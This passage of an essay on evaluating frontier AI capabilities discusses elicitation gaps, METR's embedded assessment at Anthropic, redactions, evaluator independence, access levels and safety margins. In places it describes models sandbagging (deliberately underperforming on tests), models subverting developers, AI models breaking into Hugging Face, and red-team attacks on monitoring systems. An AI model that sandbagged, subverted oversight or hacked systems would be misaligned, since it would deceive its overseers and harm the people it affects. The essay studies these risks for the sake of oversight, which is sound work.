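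How well outsiders can measure dangerous capabilities depends a good deal on whether they may train a model or only test it. Experiments with password-locked models showed that fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting misses. None of Faculty's listed tasks requires it to change a model's weights, though some fine-tuning would make its tests of capability and safeguards more thorough. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, which it can do by studying OpenAI's own training runs. An employee who assesses the same risks as METR might well fine-tune a model, so employee-like access could include permission to do so. Charnock and Williams's team lists training environments among the systems that embedded evaluators could use. However, METR's first long assessment at Anthropic consisted largely of interviews and data analysis.

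### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's team began work at Anthropic on 12 August, before the September commitments, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage from METR saying that Anthropic's data included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

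METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

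When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The first explanation could be a matter of elicitation. Growth of 1.9 times the old rate means that Anthropic's models made 22.8 months of old-rate progress in 12 months. Suppose weaker elicitation had held all the earlier scores down by six months' worth of progress. Six of the 22.8 months would then be scores catching up with abilities the older models already had, and the real rate would be

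(22.8 − 6)/12 = 1.4.

METR did not report finding a gap of this size. The calculation shows only that better elicitation of newer models can look like faster progress. Embedded evaluators who compare a developer's scores over time therefore need to know how the developer's elicitation changed, or rerun the older models themselves.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate had exactly doubled, other causes alone would then have raised it by about a fifth. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

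Access to unreleased models affected the answer. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate otherwise didn't change. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Both figures show acceleration, so outsiders would not have missed it entirely, but the internal models make it harder to attribute to a single jump.

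Evaluators inside a company can also study how well models do the company's real research, with tools and prompts that staff have improved through daily use. Developers want to get the most out of a model that helps with their own work, so if evaluators can observe that work, the elicitation gap should be smaller for AI research than for other dangerous capabilities. METR's result provides little evidence about how well Anthropic elicits its models' abilities in biology or hacking.

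### What Anthropic's public report left out

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that describing this as about two would have been more informative than describing it as below two.

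The public sentence was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, but it understated the acceleration, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers could not know how close the estimate was to 2.

A factor of two matters because it appears in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

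METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met that threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

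METR found the difference between the two versions of the August report by reading the private version and doing some arithmetic. No outside test of a released model could have revealed it.

### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account of AI R&D acceleration at the company. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

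Two weeks earlier, METR had published another review on worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The acceleration assessment had better terms but far more redactions, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness. Readers also need to know what the evaluator saw and how much of the argument depends on the redacted parts.

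The redactions matter more than usual because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might have read the same data differently, but the public version does not contain enough of it to check. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

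Developers have secrets to protect. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access because the developer can control the equipment and what leaves the building. But on-site evaluators may come across more secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

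### Conditions for credible evaluators

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions provide a basis for comparing the agreements that followed.

| Condition | What the letter asks for | How the agreements compare |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by the developer, no other significant business with it and no pay that depends on the findings | METR took no payment from Anthropic; Anthropic pays Accenture |
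| Varied expertise | Several organisations, free to say where they disagree | Anthropic named three and OpenAI four |
| Openness | Publication of methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions | METR could say what kind of evidence was missing; Apollo may publish the limits of its work |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding after unflattering findings | Accenture relies on Anthropic for payment; METR had raised commitments of about $71 million by August |
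| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable risk assessments | Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like; Apollo's access at OpenAI is scoped |

Accenture is the hardest case under the first condition. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so its independence depends partly on how much of that work involves Claude. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators also should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

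The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's reason for its redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster, which plausibly fits that list. A developer could therefore satisfy the letter and still withhold most of the evidence for an important conclusion. Some signatories work for organisations that embed evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, although everyone signed in a personal capacity.

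Charnock, Williams and colleagues want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a published response from the developer to each set of recommendations. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to government in the most serious cases.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in companies may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it in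 internal use, and that the developer would have detected any reasoning about subversion.

Some of these claims are easier for an outsider to check than others. One logged attempt at subversion would disprove the third, but logs without any attempts support it only if the monitoring works. METR's three-week attacks on monitoring systems are therefore useful groundwork, and they exposed weaknesses at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

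Apollo's method would also suit dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer could claim that an attacker with a stated budget could not raise the model above a stated score in biology. Embedded evaluators could then check how hard the developer had tried to exceed that score, or try to exceed it themselves. OpenAI made roughly this kind of claim about gpt-oss but did not tell METR the threshold.

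### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects to the whole approach in its title and discusses how to make the results of such access useful. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI's offices but could not query the model whose behaviour they wanted to explain. Even with full access to the model, six days might not have been enough to investigate an incident of that size.

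Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded evaluations are especially hard to repeat. Only people whom Anthropic admits can repeat METR's assessment, and the company's internal models and data will have changed by the time they arrive. By contrast, anyone with access to the same version of GPT-4 Turbo could rerun Project Zero's hacking tests and dispute the scores.

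Two embedded teams could partly make up for this if they analysed the same data separately before comparing conclusions. Staff from a single organisation, working in the same office and talking to the same employees, are more likely to make the same mistakes. The AI Evaluator Forum letter takes a step towards such comparisons by asking companies to let evaluators report their disagreements.

### The EU Code and levels of access

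The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has rules for both elicitation and outside evaluators. Signatories should use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or of the model deceiving its testers. The methods should at least match what relevant attackers could do and should reflect how people will use the model. This can mean better scaffolds, more computation at test time, or fine-tuning. Meta's restrictive prompt for CyberSecEval 2 would be hard to defend under these rules.

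Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. An Illinois law, SB 315, instead requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor could confirm that a company had run every test it promised without checking whether another team would have gotten higher scores from the model.

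The Code also calls for appropriate access but does not define it precisely. The January 2026 taxonomy of black-box, grey-box and white-box access was an attempt to fill this gap. It divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Its three levels combine the first two.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer |
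|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Companies can give outside evaluators information about a model's training data, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. This helps evaluators find blind spots and check a company's claims, at some risk of exposing trade secrets. The time evaluators get has ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

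Embedded evaluators can get more information from the developer without getting more access to the model, although in the levels the two rise together. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw forecasts for a model that did not yet exist, without needing to alter any model's weights. Anyone who downloads MiMo-V2.5 can train it towards any objective, but knows only what Xiaomi has published about how it was made. To find out how dangerous a closed model could become, evaluators need both kinds of access and enough computing power to use them.

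## Who should measure dangerous capabilities

In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's post-training raised agent success about three times as much as METR's own elicitation did. A dangerous-capability test is useful only if the testers get close to the most a model can do, so this result supports having developers run the tests themselves, but only if several other assumptions also hold.

### From larger gains to responsibility

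The argument depends on the assumptions that developers apply the same skill to danger tests as to their products, and that their advantage comes from something they cannot lend to outsiders. It also depends on developers wanting to find the highest score and reporting it. Finally, it depends on potential attackers being able to do about as much with the model as the developer can. If attackers are less skilled than the developer, a less skilled tester can stand in for them.

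The assumption about skill looked doubtful in 2024. Stein-Perlman's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) compared the tests that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published, and judged that the companies' elicitation for danger tests was quite basic and used no powerful secret techniques. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss later showed that a developer can use its full methods in a danger test, though not that developers usually do.

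A developer can give outside evaluators access to its model, but its experience of what has worked in earlier training runs is much harder to pass on. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says this work should not be considered an audit, because METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR would have needed to test the final version of the model and do its own fine-tuning, and OpenAI could have made both possible.

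The assumption about incentives fails even if nobody cheats. METR pointed out in its example protocol that a model trained as a helpful assistant is, by default, badly prepared for long autonomous tasks. A developer can therefore get a reassuringly low score without seeing the test tasks, just by not trying very hard. METR listed three ways to check a developer's effort: outside evaluators could do all the elicitation, they could review the developer's report for warning signs, or the developer could state publicly that it had done its best, with whistleblowers expected to object if it hadn't.

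Outside evaluators who elicit a model's capabilities poorly will also underestimate them, and they can have conflicts of interest too. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy.

### Whose skill sets the ceiling

The assumption about attackers depends on the threat. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer describes elicitation as a substitution. Testers stand in for the people who might misuse a model, and their result limits the risk only if they are at least as capable as those people. In the notation used earlier for elicitation methods, if R is everything the testers try and A is everything the attackers could try, the testers need

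max S(e) over R ≥ max S(e) over A.

A developer's extra skill matters only if A includes methods that other testers could not match.

| Threat | Whose skill sets the ceiling | Who is placed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A user of a public product | The most skilled malicious users, working through the product | Specialist outsiders and government institutes, if they get access before release |
| A thief of the weights | The best-equipped likely thief, possibly a state | The developer, with a government's help in describing the thief |
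| A downloader of open weights | Everyone who improves the model for as long as people use it | The developer before release and anyone afterwards, but nobody completely |
| The developer's own internal use | The developer's staff, and the model itself | The developer, with outsiders working inside the company |

Users of a public product can add only prompts, scaffolds, ways around the safeguards and perhaps some fine-tuning to what the developer has already trained. METR's part of the GPT-4 experiment was mostly work of this kind, and good outsiders do it about as well as developers, judging by METR's later comparison with Claude Code and Codex. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, Clymer's example, would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and be more skilled than them. Researchers will keep publishing better methods, but the red team can read the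 same papers as the terrorists and rerun its tests.

Safeguards also affect what such users can achieve. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that attacks its own safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them, then uses that estimate in a model of how much the product would help attackers. Knowledge of weapons and of ways around safeguards matters more here than skill in post-training.

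Someone who steals a model's weights faces no safeguards and can train the model further. If the likely thief is a small criminal group, a competent outside evaluator with the weights could match its skill. If the thief is a state with its own AI engineers and data centres, the best stand-in is probably the developer's post-training team. In that case, the argument that developers should measure danger because they can raise capability more is fairly strong, at least as far as skill goes. But developers know less than intelligence agencies about who is trying to steal weights, and they have an obvious interest in assuming the thief is weak.

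For open-weight models, Clymer doubts that any developer can find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Developers can account for better elicitation methods by forecasting the improvement or by repeating the tests. Repeating the tests helps when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it if the results get worse. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer do this and has to rely on a forecast made before release.

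Such forecasts are still very rough. In 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues and estimated how the total compute-equivalent gain from enhancements had grown over time. They grouped the enhancements into five categories, sorted the categories from the largest gain C₀ to the smallest C₄, and discounted each one more than the last because the techniques overlap:

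total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

Their totals for the five categories by late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which give a combined gain of about 45,000 with a discount of 0.6. They called that discount arbitrary. A discount of 0.4 gives about 3,000, and 0.8 gives about 2.4 million. Their line of best fit rose tenfold a year, but they mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments. A developer could not responsibly base an irreversible release on a number that depends so heavily on a guess.

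When a developer uses a model internally, the developer's staff largely determine the most it can do, since they have the best tools and the most practice. The model may also act on its own. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes dangerous-capability tests as measuring what a model can enable a particular actor to do, or in some cases what the model itself can do. It opens with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

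A model might also deliberately do badly on a test without being told to, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it cannot reason reliably about how to do so, its scores fit the trend from smaller models, and it does not fail easy problems while solving hard ones. A model that sandbagged only on safety research would stand out. If it sandbagged on all research, it would have to keep doing so despite the work of the many engineers whose job is to make it better at research. This evidence works less well when nobody knows what level of ability to expect, as with fooling the probes that monitor a model's internal states.

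Training the model on the dangerous task is a more direct check, but it can also fail. On RE-Bench, AI agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts. A model trained to copy human demonstrations might therefore do worse than it would with its own strategies. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem but can fail if the model declines to try the strategies that would reveal its ability. Most of these checks require the developer's smaller models, training records and software, so outside evaluators could run them properly only by working inside the company.

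### Before and after safeguards

Someone who steals a model can use it without the safeguards that customers get, so one score cannot cover both cases. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test both a version that refuses nothing and the version with safeguards. They also consider what a developer should do after each combination of results.

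| | The safeguarded version reliably refuses | The safeguarded version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer as a product or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | May be safe as a restricted product, with strong security against theft and no open weights | Not ready for any kind of release |

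If weak elicitation misses a dangerous capability, the developer will place the model in the top row and may publish the weights. Tests of the safeguarded version also give only a lower bound on the harm a user could cause, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

In early 2025, few companies reported both results. OpenAI did so in detail for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without saying how often it still refused. Meta described some tests in CyberSecEval 3 as having no guardrails, though the models kept refusing. Google reported danger tests only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, but its cloud service let customers fine-tune two of the models on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

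Outside evaluators and government institutes also tested mainly safeguarded versions, perhaps because companies gave them nothing else. It is the developer's job to produce a version without safeguards, and this may take extra training. If a company teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage of training, it has no earlier version that is helpful but does not refuse. Once the company has made one, either the company or outside evaluators can test it. Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give the results for both versions to approved government bodies and to publish a minimum amount of information about them.

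### A worked safety margin

A test measures a model on one day, but a decision based on the result may last for months. METR's protocol therefore has separate thresholds for holding a model's weights, using it internally, deploying it and building a stronger successor, and the safety margin varies among them. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a safety margin like this in 2023. Every enhancement in their survey had a one-off cost of less than a tenth of the cost of pretraining, and often less than a thousandth.

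Suppose a model scores 42% on a hacking test and the developer has set a danger threshold of 70%. An outside team has shown that a better scaffold adds 8 points. The developer plans another round of post-training over the next six months, and its last three rounds raised comparable scores by 8, 12 and 22 points, an average of 14. All these numbers are invented. With an average round, the projected score is

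42 + 8 + 14 = 64.

With a round as good as the best of the three, it is

42 + 8 + 22 = 72.

The first projection is 6 points below the threshold, and the second crosses it. The developer could add the safeguards now or test again after three months. If half of the larger gain has arrived by then, the projected score is 61, which is still below the threshold, so the developer can wait for that test. More frequent tests therefore allow a smaller margin for a model the developer still controls, but not for stolen weights, where the margin has to cover whatever the thief might do for as long as the model is useful.

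The two allowances may also overlap. Post-training might teach the model to do what the scaffold did for it, and then the cautious projection would be as low as 42 + 22 = 64. Running the scaffold again after each round of post-training would show whether they overlap.

Neither side can calculate this margin well alone. The developer knows how much its earlier rounds of post-training added, while outsiders see only released models, which may also differ in pretraining. An outside team is better placed to measure the 8 points, because the developer has little reason to look for a scaffold that brings its model closer to the threshold.

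Choosing between 14 and 22 points means deciding how much risk to accept. One contributor to the discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* thinks that strict guarantees about future elicitation are impossible, but that probabilistic forecasts can be made. Developers could treat a model as dangerous if the upper end of a 95% forecast crosses the threshold. With only three earlier rounds, however, nobody could estimate that upper end with much confidence. Barnett and Thiergart write that protection has to go beyond what the tests have demonstrated, but that we "cannot be certain how far beyond".

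In 2024, METR was willing to defend only one very cautious threshold. It thought a model with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Frontier models have since passed the one-hour threshold, so developers now need a margin for a range where METR made no recommendation.

### Dividing the work

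Thurnherr and colleagues first ask which actors are capable of developing a given test, and then which of them is most suitable. Their criteria include expertise, access to the model, access to classified information, urgency, cost, incentives and how easily someone else could verify the result. The paper covers developing tests rather than running them, but the two overlap because a tester who adapts prompts and tools to one model needs much the same access as someone running the final test.

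METR's protocol and guidelines let developers measure dangerous capabilities while outsiders check the method. The developer already has the skill, computing power and weights, and no secrets have to leave the company. Under METR's elicitation guidelines (2024), the checker reads the test transcripts to confirm that each failed run has an explanation and that the testers fixed every failure that was easy to fix. The checker also looks for warning signs, such as an agent that often fails easy tasks, or a score that falls after the developer excludes or repeats some runs.

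A checker sees only what the developer tried. METR's guidelines partly address this problem by suggesting that the developer test its method on a password-locked model. If the method recovers most of the hidden ability, that is some reason to think it would do so on the real model. Clymer notes that such trials are limited because the researchers hid the ability artificially, and because nobody can build a trial for an ability that no one has yet drawn out.

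Others want outsiders to measure dangerous capabilities, with access close to the developer's. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that evaluators should get deeper access than users will, including at least a version without refusals or safety filters, and preferably good access to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Charnock and colleagues add that better access would reduce false alarms, because evaluators could repeat tests that gave surprising results and would know more about the model.

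Developers reasonably worry that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar problems with temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, logs of what visitors open and a dedicated contact person. These measures help more with secrecy than with evaluators' lack of skill. Access alone will not make an evaluator good at reinforcement learning on a frontier model if they have never done it, so for the theft case they may need to direct the developer's own training team.

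Outside evaluators are also scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The cost of testing is a smaller obstacle. METR designed its protocol to cost under $2 million and take less than a month, so ten evaluations a year would cost a developer under $20 million.

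The case for government testing is strongest where tests involve state secrets. Thurnherr and colleagues, for example, would have government institutes develop a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the test may require classified information and the harm would fall on the public. The test would involve deep access to the model and thorough elicitation. They also cite a review of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private auditors they appoint, tend to be more involved when the risk is high and the information is sensitive. The UK's AI Security Institute does its own elicitation because it could otherwise underestimate what skilled or malicious users might achieve.

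Thurnherr and colleagues would limit government involvement because too much of it can make evaluation less efficient, and because an institute that loses its budget could become a single point of failure. For hacking tests that need no special access, and for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons with unclassified information, they would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. Governments could also negotiate access for evaluators, who would then depend less on the companies' goodwill. Government institutes seem to expect to share the work with outside evaluators in this way. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of such institutes, is written for third-party evaluators and covers elicitation.

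Open bounties have supporters too, such as Petrov and Volkov of Palisade, whose hacking contests attracted agents that beat Palisade's own. Bounties can also pay for the tests themselves, as when METR offered one in December 2023 for ideas, specifications and working versions of hard tasks for AI agents. But a developer can hardly give strangers an unreleased model without safeguards, and a public contest in making weapons would teach people who might misuse the knowledge. Organisers can avoid most of these problems by using released models and harmless stand-in tasks, and by asking for submissions in private. Bounties are therefore useful mainly for measuring the danger from misuse of public products and open weights, and add little for theft of an unreleased model or for internal use.

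The remaining option is for both developers and outsiders to measure, and to publish the differences. Stein-Perlman recommended in 2024 that developers publish enough detail for others to run the same tests and compare scores. Each side then has a reason to try harder, and if two sound scores differ, the lower one understates the model's capability. If a developer reports 42% and an outsider gets 50% from the same model version under the same rules, the developer's elicitation gap was at least 8 percentage points.

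Having two teams run every test would be expensive, and their scores can differ because they counted attempts differently, as may have happened when Anthropic and METR ran RE-Bench. Matching scores can also mislead if both teams overlooked the same technique. The cost is easier to justify when a score is within the safety margin of a threshold, because a few points could then change the decision. Both teams would also have to describe their methods. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust their results.

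### The evaluator's dilemma

Some people object to outside evaluators taking on more of this work and would prefer them to campaign for a pause in AI development. In the debate under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a critic of METR said that evaluators either miss the relevant capabilities and create unwarranted confidence, or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". On this view, evaluators who are good at elicitation help the companies build more capable AI.

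Evaluators can reduce the false comfort without becoming the best agent-builders. For example, METR's guidelines let them count a failed run as a success if it failed only because of an easily fixed fault, and Stein-Perlman accepts weak elicitation if the safety margin is large enough. But evaluators still have to use the core techniques, such as fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools, because these can add so much to measured capability. Even then, the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict.

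An evaluator can publish a score and keep the method private. One participant in the debate suggested that if a strange enough prompt got an old model like GPT-3 to explain how to make a new biological weapon, evaluators should show policymakers the result and keep the prompt secret. Other teams then couldn't check the method, so someone trustworthy, such as a government institute, would have to repeat the test in private.

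Evaluators can also answer that companies learn little from them. Developers already put enormous effort into making their models better agents, and METR added little to GPT-4 by comparison. This answer is convincing for general agent work, where developers have the most skill and commercial incentive. But an evaluator who adds little to a model may also be missing much of what the model can do. The dilemma is weakest for abilities with few commercial uses, such as planning a biological attack, where an evaluator could find a large gap without giving developers much they want. It remains difficult for hacking and AI research, because a scaffold that reveals a danger there is also a better product.

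In the post that started the debate, the author had already admitted that research into untapped capability would itself advance capabilities, since techniques that work on weaker models would probably work on newer ones too.
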